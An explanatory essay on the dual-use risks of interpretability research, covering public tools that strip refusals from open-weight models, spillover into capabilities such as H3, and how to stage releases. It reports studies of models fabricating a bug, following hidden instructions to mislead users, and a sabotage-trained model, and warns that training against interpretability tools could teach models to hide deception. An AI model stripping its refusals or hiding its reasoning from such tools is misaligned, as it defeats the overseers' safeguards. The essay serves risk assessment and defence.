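To change a model's behaviour on purpose, a person has to find the pattern in the model that produces it, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Both steps work the same way whether the behaviour is good or bad. For example, steering with a pattern for honesty could make a model more honest or less honest.

Barez and colleagues describe interpretability methods as "inherently dual-use", meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. Detailed findings about a safeguard could help attackers as well as the people who maintain it. A method for correcting a factual error in a model can also insert one, and steering can produce harmful behaviour as easily as it can suppress it. Barez and colleagues class this dual use as a current risk and compare it to the risk from red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

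Published interpretability research has already been misused in at least one case. After researchers published findings on how models refuse requests, other people built public tools that remove refusal from open-weight models.

These methods need access to a model's weights or activations, which usually means an open-weight model. With a closed model, only the company's staff or someone who steals the weights can use the methods, unless the company gives users a way to apply them. An attacker might still learn something about a closed model by studying an open one, though Chlenski and colleagues found that open models are an imperfect guide to closed ones.

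The risk from a tool can also grow after its release. For example, the published J-lens code will probably work on open-weight models that nobody has trained yet. If those models are much more capable, someone who uses the code to change their behaviour could do more damage. A group that assesses a tool's risk using only today's open models will miss this increase.

#### Whether dual use justifies restrictions

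Barez and colleagues argue that dual use is a problem for how people deploy and evaluate interpretability research, not a reason to restrict the research itself. They say that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attack and defence, and that openness exposes hidden failures.

The first argument is weaker because attackers might gain more even if both sides gain. A company can update a closed model when someone finds a weakness, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. The second argument has better support, since outsiders have corrected several mistakes in released methods, including the J-lens's poor readings of early layers.

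Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research, but they advise researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm is great enough. They also suggest that developers test their systems against attackers who know everything about the safeguards. If a safeguard withstands such a test, publishing how it works should do little harm.

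#### What a release adds to retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it on examples of the behaviour they want, without any interpretability research. The harm to count against a release is therefore only the extra harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people want to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model. Without the release, 400 of them succeed by retraining. With it, 450 succeed, and all of them use the new tool because it is easier. The tool has 450 harmful users, but the release has added only 50. Someone who counted the tool's users would overstate its effect by a factor of nine. (The numbers are invented.)

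How much the extra 50 people matter depends on who they are. People who could not retrain a model may also lack the skill to carry out a harmful plan. But skill with neural networks is a poor measure of other skills, and a competent chemist or fraudster might be unable to retrain a model.

Attacking a model with a released method could take fewer resources than retraining it, which requires suitable examples and enough computing power. The method could also be more precise, leaving the model's other abilities intact. But the swaps described earlier often failed or changed more than the researchers intended, so retraining may sometimes work better.

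An experiment could measure how much difference a released tool makes, without creating a dangerous model. Researchers could train a harmless behavior into an open-weight model, such as ending every answer with a proverb, and ask people to remove that behavior. Half would have the released tool and half only ordinary training software. The researchers would compare how many people in each group succeeded, how long they took and how much worse the model became at other tasks.

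#### Hosted demos

A hosted demo gives programmers little that a paper with working code doesn't. The demos described earlier mostly use open-weight models, which they could download themselves, and running the code privately avoids the website's limits.

Someone who can't program could misuse a demo more easily than released code. They might be able to change a model's behaviour with a slider, and a searchable list of labelled features saves the work of finding the relevant one. But they would get only the text the altered model produces, not the model itself. The website's owners can also remove a feature, limit use or close the demo, but they can't recall code that people have downloaded.

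Golden Gate Claude was unusual because it gave the public an altered version of a closed model. Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, and visitors could not change either. Letting visitors adjust any of the millions of features in Claude would have demonstrated the same research but carried a much greater risk.

### Arguments about capability spillover

People who worry about spillover think AI is already progressing too fast for safety research to keep up. If they are right, a result that makes models more capable could do harm even if nobody misuses it.

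Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, set out the problem for interpretability in 2023. They described three ways in which the research could speed up progress:

- An attempt to make a model easier to understand could directly make it more capable. They knew of no case in which this had happened.
- A finding could give someone else the idea for a better model. They knew of two papers like this.
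- A tool that shows what a model has learned could help developers test changes faster.

They thought the risk would probably grow as interpretability improved, because a tool that explains why a model makes a mistake could help its developers fix a weakness in arithmetic as well as a safety problem. The lack of spillover into capabilities so far might only mean that the tools were not yet good enough to help with either.

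Hobbhahn and Chan thought the decision to publish should depend mainly on how much the work would help safety compared with capabilities, but they did not think one rule could cover every case. The table lists their considerations.

| Consideration | Favours wide publication | Favours caution |
|---|---|---|
| Type of result | A way to detect a problem, or another example of something already known | A basic new insight into how networks learn or compute |
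| Likely readers | Mostly people who work on safety | A large machine learning audience, most of whom want to improve performance |
| People who could use it for safety | Newcomers and outsiders who would not see a private draft | A small group who could share it privately |
| Effect on future models | They become more capable but also easier to understand | They become more capable and no easier to understand |

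They recommended caution when in doubt, because nobody can reliably withdraw something from the internet. They also warned against relying on a good track record. Most results have little effect, but a few have a very large one, so a group that has published five minor papers without causing harm has learned little about the risk from a major discovery. For work with a high potential to improve capabilities, they suggested sharing it first with a few trusted readers.

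#### The case for closing some of the work

In 2023 Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made a stronger case for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He considered interpretability some of the best research that many people could work on gradually, but he did not think researchers should do all of it in public indefinitely.

Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. However, he expected that if the field ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would start to produce serious capability improvements first, so researchers would need to begin working privately before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more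 powerful models.

He acknowledged that this would slow the research, and said people should worry first about work that openly aims to improve capabilities. He presented his post mainly as an argument that a trade-off exists, and left researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have two of the best-known interpretability groups, and both companies also build leading AI models. If they stopped publishing their interpretability research, they could still use the results themselves. Not publishing would keep the results from their competitors, but also from academics and independent researchers.

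#### The costs of secrecy

Readers of Soares's post raised several objections. One thought that people underestimate the harm done by secrecy when they think of interpretability as a search for one great insight. This commenter said that the research also produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The comment gave the comparison of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks.

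The history of the J-lens supports this view, since people outside Anthropic found several of its faults. A closed network might have included some of these people, but probably not the beginner who tested GPT-2.

The same commenter would accept spillover that put capabilities six months further ahead after five years if everyone could easily inspect their models by then. That is a 10% speed-up in capabilities progress.

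Whether open publication is worthwhile despite speeding up AI capabilities depends on how much it speeds up safety research. Suppose that, at the present pace, a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in eight years, but researchers need ten to make it safe. They would finish two years too late. If open publication makes capabilities progress 10% faster, the dangerous AI would arrive in 8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 7.3 years instead.

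| Speed-up in safety research | Time needed for safety | Delay after the dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 9.5 years | About 2.3 years |
| 20% | 10 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 8.3 years | About 1.1 years |

Publication makes matters worse with a 5% gain for safety but helps with a 20% gain, even though the dangerous AI arrives sooner. Soares accepted that sharing research could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome while bringing powerful AI closer, but suspected that it would not in practice. He and the commenter disagree mostly about the size of these percentages, which nobody has measured.

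Many more researchers work on capabilities than on safety. Some argue that a new interpretability result will therefore make a large proportional difference to safety and hardly any to capabilities. Others reply that most people who read the result will use it to improve performance. Each argument could be right about some results, since a tool for detecting deception has few uses outside safety, while a discovery about how models store information could interest almost anyone who builds them.

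Another objection was that only cautious researchers would hold back, so those who saw no danger might end up building the most powerful systems.

### Cases of spillover

#### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*. These are parts of a model's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

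"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text, account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The paper gives strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for larger ones. It presents interpretability research as a possible way to address safety problems.

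Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to design a new type of language model. They wanted an alternative to attention, which compares every token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

A *state space model* (SSM) avoids this by updating a running summary of the text:

*xᵢ* = *A xᵢ₋₁* + *B uᵢ*

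Here *uᵢ* is the current input, *xᵢ* is the updated summary, and *A* and *B* control what the model keeps and what it adds. The computation needed to train such a model grows roughly with *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length of the text. But existing SSMs were worse than transformers at predicting language.

To find out why, the researchers used two simple tasks related to induction heads. In one, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and had to answer "2". Attention solved both tasks, but the two older SSMs they tested did not.

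The researchers concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering what followed a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed a layer called H3 to provide both:

output = *Q* × SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) × *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the input. When the layer reaches the "2" in "a 2", SSM₁ still holds the "a", so the layer can link the "2" to the "a", and SSM₂ stores the result. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* lets the stored "2" through.

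In the table, scores on the two tasks are percentages, and chance would give 5% on the first and 25% on the second. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column is for hybrid models that keep two ordinary attention layers.

| Design | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | Not given |
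| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | – |

H3 came close to the transformer's performance. Without attention layers, it had a perplexity 3 points lower than that of the best older SSM. The tasks inspired by induction heads clearly helped, so safety-motivated research contributed to a more capable design.

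However, the result that attracted the most attention was the H3 hybrid's 1-point advantage over the transformer. The hybrid with Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on both tasks, beat the transformer by 0.8 points. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage therefore came from combining an SSM with attention, and the new layer added only about 0.2 points. Fu and colleagues also sped up training by adapting the calculations to modern chips, which had nothing to do with induction heads.

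*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) describes a successor that uses no attention and reports that it matched the quality of a GPT-style model with 20% less computation. At 355 million parameters, Hyena used about 18% less computation for nearly the same perplexity, but a smaller version saved almost nothing. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

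Several researchers may have been too quick in 2023 to dismiss the idea that H3 was a warning, on the grounds that ideas of this kind rarely keep working in larger models. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, later developed Mamba with Albert Gu, and Barez and colleagues discuss Mamba as one of the main alternatives to the transformer. It is much less clear how much research on induction heads contributed to Mamba, or whether its developers would have found the same weaknesses without that research.

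#### Potts's argument from attention

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list of improvements. Christopher Potts, of Stanford University, wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He was answering people who think interpretability has achieved little, so he presents some of the cases that worry Soares's supporters as successes.

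In his earliest example, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of analysing an image classifier to find a design that set a record on ImageNet, a standard test. He also cites H3, better steering of language models, and a change to vision models that followed from studying their internal tokens.

Potts gives most weight to the study of attention. Researchers noticed, for example, that models direct a lot of attention to certain tokens for no obvious reason, and he writes that years of such observations led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Studying how transformers represent the order of words also led to better methods that helped models handle much longer texts. Potts thinks scaling up the older method of representing word order would not have been enough. This is his reply to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power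 eventually beat designs based on human insight.

His conclusion depends on a broad definition of interpretability, which includes work on attention that he acknowledges was largely informal and relied on intuition. Under this definition, interpretability has often improved models. Hobbhahn and Chan could find only two such cases, but they were discussing the narrower field of mechanistic interpretability, so they disagree with him less than it seems. The broad definition also covers much of what any engineer does to find out why a model is failing, which few people would want to keep secret.

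Potts is less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety, and wrote that he still had no success story to point to. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. According to Potts, people detected this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or helped to find a solution.

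Together, these views weaken the case for open publication more than either does alone. If interpretability has improved models many times but has not yet clearly made one safer, its benefits so far have been mostly to capabilities. Potts does not see this as a problem. He recommends that the field seek more "concrete wins" in improving models and rely less on AI safety as its main purpose.

### Interpretability in training

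More recent work uses interpretability to change how developers train models. Barez and colleagues recommend one such method, training data attribution, for shaping what a model learns. The method estimates which training texts most influenced a particular behaviour. A developer could use it to find and remove texts that teach a model about biological weapons, or to find the texts that most improved its mathematics and add more like them.

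#### Reflection training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another method, counterfactual reflection training, which is based on the claim that a model reasons with patterns for things it might say. If that is right, teaching a model what to say if asked about a situation should change how it thinks about that situation, even when nobody asks.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

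1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's normal training, let the model start each one, and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
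4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code instead. The model took over and had to write a progress report. In the other, the model played a role such as a medical consultant and had hidden instructions to mislead the user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (openly admitting the deception) to 1 (fully carrying it out).

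The researchers also removed the J-lens patterns for the words about ethics and reflection that training had made more prominent, to check whether those patterns caused the improvement.

| Test | Model | Score | Score with those patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
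| Hidden instructions | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The training made the model much more honest in both tests. In the first, removing the J-space patterns almost eliminated the improvement. In the second, removing them also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model was still far more honest than the original. The patterns therefore explain most of the improvement in the first test but only part of it in the second. The first test has only 27 cases, and both tests rely on a language model's judgement.

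This experiment is also an example of dual use, since the researchers could partly undo the safety improvement by changing the model's internals. Outsiders cannot change Claude's internals, but they could apply the training method to an open-weight model, using principles they choose.

Gurnee and colleagues call their method a "general-purpose training technique". They relate it to earlier work in which training a model on written reasoning made it better at solving problems, even when it no longer wrote the reasoning out. They applied a similar idea to ethical principles. If someone replaced those principles with advice on checking a calculation, the method might make the model better at mathematics, though the two honesty tests cannot show whether it would.

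#### Training against the tools

Using interpretability in training could also make the tools less reliable for checking a model. After reflection training, words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared more often in the J-space. The increase seems to have reflected a real change in this experiment, because the model also behaved better. But if a developer kept training a model until the J-lens stopped showing words such as "fake" and "trick", the model might have become honest, or it might represent deception in a form the lens cannot detect.

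Barez and colleagues warn that capable models could learn to hide information from published methods, which would force researchers to keep developing new ones. Hobbhahn and Chan raise a similar concern about published tests for deception and suggest keeping some in reserve. Publication would have this drawback even if nobody intended harm and the models became no more capable.

### Separating safety from capability

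Researchers' motives don't reliably predict how people will use their results. The induction head study was meant to improve AI safety, but within months another group had used it to design a faster kind of language model.

Tests before and after a change are more useful. Researchers could measure a model's honesty and its performance on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, translation and programming. If honesty improved and the other scores stayed the same, most of the gain would be in safety. Testing a second version of the model, trained for the same length of time on ordinary text, would help show whether extra training alone had changed the scores.

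Some improvements advance both safety and capabilities. A programming assistant that admits it found no bug is more honest than one that invents a bug, and more useful to customers. One reader of Soares's post went further and argued that any effective way of controlling a powerful AI is itself a capability. Even a change that only improved safety could speed up the spread of AI, because a company might start using a model for important work once it could trust the model to follow instructions.

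When Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their views, Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making models easier to understand often make them perform worse. Developers who care only about performance have little reason to use methods that do this, so publishing them is less likely to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

Gains in capability are also easier to measure than gains in safety. Fu and colleagues could report a difference of 0.2 in perplexity, but there is no agreed measure of how much safer a model has become. People who compare the two may give too much weight to capabilities because those gains have been measured, or too much to safety because they can imagine large future benefits that nobody has yet had to demonstrate.

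The form of a release matters less for spillover than for misuse. Fu and colleagues needed only the idea behind induction heads and some simple tasks to test it, so withholding a demo or video would have made no difference. Preventing this kind of spillover would have required withholding the finding itself. Code and trained components matter more when a developer wants to use a tool repeatedly to improve a model, which was Hobbhahn and Chan's third route.

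## Choosing what to release and in what form

A group can decide separately whether to publish each part of a release, because the parts have different benefits and risks. It also matters whether the group could withdraw a part if something went wrong.

| Part | Main benefit | Main risk | Can the group withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Other researchers can assess the finding and build on it | Someone uses the idea to misuse a model or build a more powerful one | No. A retraction warns readers, but they still know the idea |
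| Code | Others can check the method without rebuilding it | People misuse it or repeat a mistake in it | Not from people who have already downloaded it |
| Trained components | Others save the cost of training or fitting their own | People with harmful aims save the same cost | Not from people who have already downloaded them |
| Hosted demo | People who cannot program can try the method | Visitors misread the display or produce harmful text | Yes, but saved outputs remain |
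| Video and articles | The finding reaches people who will not read the paper | Viewers hear the claim without its limits | The group can delete the original, but not copies or news reports |

### What a group can take back

A licence can make a code release permanent in law as well as in practice. Anthropic published the J-lens code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and change it. If the company deleted its repository, anyone with a copy could still legally republish the code.

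People can also remake trained components. For example, *jspace-lenses* offers independently fitted lenses for a Qwen model and a Llama model. If Neuronpedia removed its own lenses for those models, users would only have to download the independent ones elsewhere.

A demo is easier to withdraw, but only while nobody else can rebuild it. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate website that uses Anthropic's code and Neuronpedia's lenses, also lets visitors swap concepts, and it could stay online if Neuronpedia closed the original demo. A group that wants to be able to withdraw its demo therefore has to hold back the code and components behind it.

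### Limits that groups already use

A group can also release something with restrictions or after extra checks:

- Anthropic and Neuronpedia built the J-lens demo on open-weight models, so visitors cannot use it to change Claude.
- Anthropic kept Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. This left less time for misuse, but also less time for anyone to repeat a test.
- In the same demo, Anthropic offered only one harmless feature, so nobody could turn up a dangerous one.
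- The Neuron Persona Library has a content warning. This prepares visitors for offensive replies but does not prevent misuse.
- Anthropic commissioned outside commentaries on the J-space paper and changed the paper partly in response.

Leaving out dangerous features can make a demo less representative. The group can reduce this problem by stating how many features it removed and why, then showing a random sample of the rest.

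#### Telling the developer first

Researchers sometimes find a weakness in another organisation's model, such as a pattern that switches off its refusals. They can tell the developer privately and agree on a publication date that leaves time to fix it. Without a fixed date, the developer could delay publication indefinitely.

Software security has established ways to report weaknesses, including "bug bounties", which reward people who find them. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), general-purpose AI did not yet have comparable arrangements. The article describes a workshop where many speakers called for "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protections for outsiders who test AI systems. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, discussed attacks that extract personal information from a model's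 training data or steal part of a commercial model. Publishing details of such an attack before the developer has responded could show other people how to carry it out.

Advance notice helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers may therefore still need to leave some details out of the paper.

### Structured access to closed models

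*Structured access* means letting outsiders study a closed model's internals under supervision, without giving them the weights. They could then check claims that only the company can test now, such as how often swaps work on Claude.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no known closed model gives users access to its internal states. Open weights, which provide that access, are enough for many interpretability questions, but some also require the training data or versions of the model saved during training.

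According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have only *black-box access*, which lets them send prompts to a model and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes *white-box access*, which also lets evaluators read activations, calculate gradients and retrain the model for a test. White-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risk, because someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights.

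The company can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and having evaluators query it through an interface, or by having them work on site. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. Clean teams are people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

Checking the J-lens results might require much less access. Outsiders could send Anthropic new factual questions and swaps to try, and the company could return only Claude's answers. If the true success rate were 70%, chance could easily move the result by 13 percentage points in either direction with 50 questions, but only by about 4 points with 500. The outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic to perform the swaps correctly, unless someone independent could watch.

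#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised broader access by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and talk to staff.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own funding.

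The public will benefit less if evaluators cannot publish what they find. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

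Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

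These terms matter especially for interpretability, because details of a model's internals could be both trade secrets and evidence for a safety claim. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and have an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. Anthropic was still working out what its embedded evaluators could access, so it is unclear whether they will be able to use tools such as the J-lens on Claude.

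### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they do not include its checklist. On it, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", or answer "N/A" if the paper poses no such risk. The checklist's guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters.

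Three interpretability papers from 2026 give this answer:

- Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, present a new way to train SAEs. They explain that the paper uses existing resources and "releases only the research code".
- Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose features that can have more than one direction. Their reason is "Our model is not high risk of misuse."
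- Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, make pictures of what features in an image generator respond to. They state that they release no new generators, datasets or "other high-risk assets".

These answers are reasonable because the question is about models and data. A method for changing a model's behaviour can fall outside that scope, even if the method has harmful uses.

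A separate question about broader impacts has a wider scope, and its guidelines list harms for authors to consider from misuse, from technology that works correctly and from technology that gives incorrect results. Incorrect results are an obvious concern for interpretability, but none of the three papers mentions them in its answer.

Zeng and colleagues foresee no direct negative impacts, because their method works on models that are already public and does not enable new harmful applications. The first reason is weak, since people have used interpretability findings to remove refusals from public models. But the paper's main experiments use a Llama model with only one billion parameters, so the immediate risk is probably small. Dalili and Mahdavi also answer "N/A" to this question.

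Szokalski and Modrzejewski note that their method could help someone find features useful for evading content filters, but they consider this dual-use risk low because the method adds no new ability to generate images.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, include an appendix on responsible release. They write that better interpretability tools could help capable people adapt a model's behaviour in undesirable ways. They expect little direct risk from their own work because it uses GPT-2 and artificial prompts and releases no new weights.

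These four papers are examples, not a survey, so they do not show how often authors discuss dual use.

Other parts of the NeurIPS checklist encourage openness. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but it expects them to give others a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as access to a hosted model. A group worried about misuse might therefore be able to offer controlled access instead of downloadable components.

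The ACL conferences on language research have a similar checklist, which ACL Rolling Review says it based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Since EMNLP 2025, organisers have published the completed checklists with accepted papers, under a rule announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can then challenge a group's answers.

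### Practices against overclaiming

#### State how much of the model the result covers

In its post on the J-space, Anthropic says the patterns in it account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say their work is limited to one model, one layer and 30 channels.

#### Name the test behind each statement

Anthropic does this well in another part of its post. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before Claude answered "soccer", but the company tells readers that this alone is only a correlation. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" pattern with one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". Each test supports a different claim:

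| Test | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Soccer" appears in the lens | The model's state contains a pattern associated with soccer | The model uses the pattern to answer |
| Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes the answer | The model uses the pattern in this task | The model uses it in other tasks |
| Removing the whole J-space lowers a score | Removing it disrupts this task | The J-space matters more than another part of the same size |

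#### Show random examples as well as chosen ones

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested connections between parts of GPT-2 to see whether changing one part affected the other. The 50 connections that their method ranked highest had an average influence score of 0.373, compared with 0.122 for 50 random ones. The ranking helped, but 29 of the random connections also passed the statistical test. A reader shown only a few successful examples would not know how often random connections also pass the test.

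#### Include a baseline and some failures

The same researchers used graphs of GPT-2's internals to identify which of two changes someone had made to a prompt. Their best graph method was right every time, but so was a simple classifier that saw only the text of the prompts, which means the task did not require information about the model's internals.

A further test used two changes that left the same number of names in each prompt. The text-only classifier fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The graph method still scored 100%, as did a classifier using the raw measurements. The graphs may make those measurements easier to study, but they did not improve accuracy here.

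A demo can include a similar comparison. Anthropic applied the J-lens to a model it had trained to sabotage code, and words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared even on an ordinary coding request. The company reports that no such words appeared for the unmodified model. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether the lens shows such words for any coding request.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski also report a partial failure. Their method produced human figures for one feature at two stages of image generation, but plain images at a third. NeurIPS (2026) now has a submission category for negative results and promises in its checklist that reviewers will not penalise authors for honesty about limitations.

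#### Put the limits where people will see them

Many viewers of a video will never read the paper, so the video should include the main limitation, preferably next to the claim it qualifies. For the factual questions, a narrator could say that the swap gave the expected answer on 70% of the 50 prompts.

Writers can also mark how well established each result is. In a diagram of interpretability methods, Barez and colleagues show formally published work in orange and work without peer review in green. Readers can then see which results have had less formal scrutiny, though peer review does not guarantee that a result is correct.

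#### What researchers have tested

The experiments on GPT-2 and on random networks show that baselines and random comparisons can reveal mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether any of these practices changes what the public believes. A group could test this by showing one audience a video that states the experiment's main limitation, showing another audience the same video without it, and asking both what the experiment proved.

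### Upkeep and hosting

Researchers can publish a paper and then move on, but someone has to maintain the code and pay for the computers that run a demo. People outside the group that published the research often do this work and pay these bills.

More than a year after Anthropic released circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia thanked Michael Hanna, one of the library's original developers, for keeping it up to date. In the same newsletter post, which was about *jacobian-lens*, Neuronpedia credited David Chanin with fixes and updates to SAELens. If a library depends on one or two people, it may stop working with new models when they leave.

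Trained components are fairly cheap to store. A lens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *jspace-lenses* has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers:

4,096 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 537 million numbers

At two bytes per number, this is about 1.1 gigabytes.

A live demo costs more because it also has to run the model. If a suitable graphics processor cost $2 an hour (an invented price), running one continuously would cost $2 × 24 × 365 = $17,520 a year. Ten models that each needed their own processor would cost $175,200 a year. Loading a model only when a visitor requests it would be cheaper, but the visitor would have to wait.

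In its announcement of circuit-tracer, Anthropic credits the people who built the library and the website but doesn't say who pays to run the site. A company that benefits from the publicity could at least fund the hosting for a fixed period. The group releasing a demo should also state who will fix errors and when it expects to close the demo.

A page of saved results would cost much less than a live demo because it does not run a model for each visitor. Visitors could not enter their own prompts, but they could still study the examples after the live version closed. The page would need a note if researchers later found a fault in the method.

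### An invented release

Suppose a university group builds a tool that finds the feature behind refusals in an open-weight model and lets users adjust it. Turning the feature up makes the model refuse more requests, and turning it down makes it answer dangerous ones. The group wants to help other researchers make refusals more reliable.

People can already remove a model's refusals by retraining it or using existing tools, so the group should consider only the harm its own tool would add. To estimate that harm, the group trains a harmless habit into the model and then removes it. The new tool removes the habit more easily than retraining does and damages the model's other abilities less, so releasing the tool would probably add some risk.

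| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Publish the method and results, but leave out the location of the refusal feature and the settings that switch it off | Readers can assess the main claim without a ready-made way to remove refusals |
| Code | Give it to a few trusted researchers first, then decide whether to publish it | The group cannot recall the code, and anyone who had it could probably find the missing details |
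| Demo | Open it now, but let visitors only turn the feature up on prepared prompts | People without programming skills can see the effect but cannot turn refusals off, and the group can close the demo |

The case for delaying the code's release depends on how likely the group thinks a serious problem is. Suppose other researchers would lose 10 units of benefit if the release were delayed by a month. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the code has a harmful use the group has missed, which would cause 300 units of harm. If that use exists, a month of private testing would have a 60% chance of finding it, and the group could then prevent the harm.

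- Expected harm if the group publishes now: 0.05 × 300 = 15 units
- Expected harm after a month of testing: 0.05 × 0.40 × 300 = 6 units

The delay would prevent 9 units of expected harm but lose 10 units of benefit, so the group should publish now. If the chance of a problem were 10%, the delay would prevent 18 units and be worth it. The group won't know these numbers precisely, but it can ask the trusted researchers how likely they think a serious problem is.

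The demo needs less caution because the group could shut it down at the first sign of trouble, before most of the harm occurred. This works only while the code and trained components are private, because other people could otherwise use them to build a version that also turns the feature down.

The group should reconsider its decisions when a more capable open-weight model appears. It could decide against adding the new model to its demo or training components for it.
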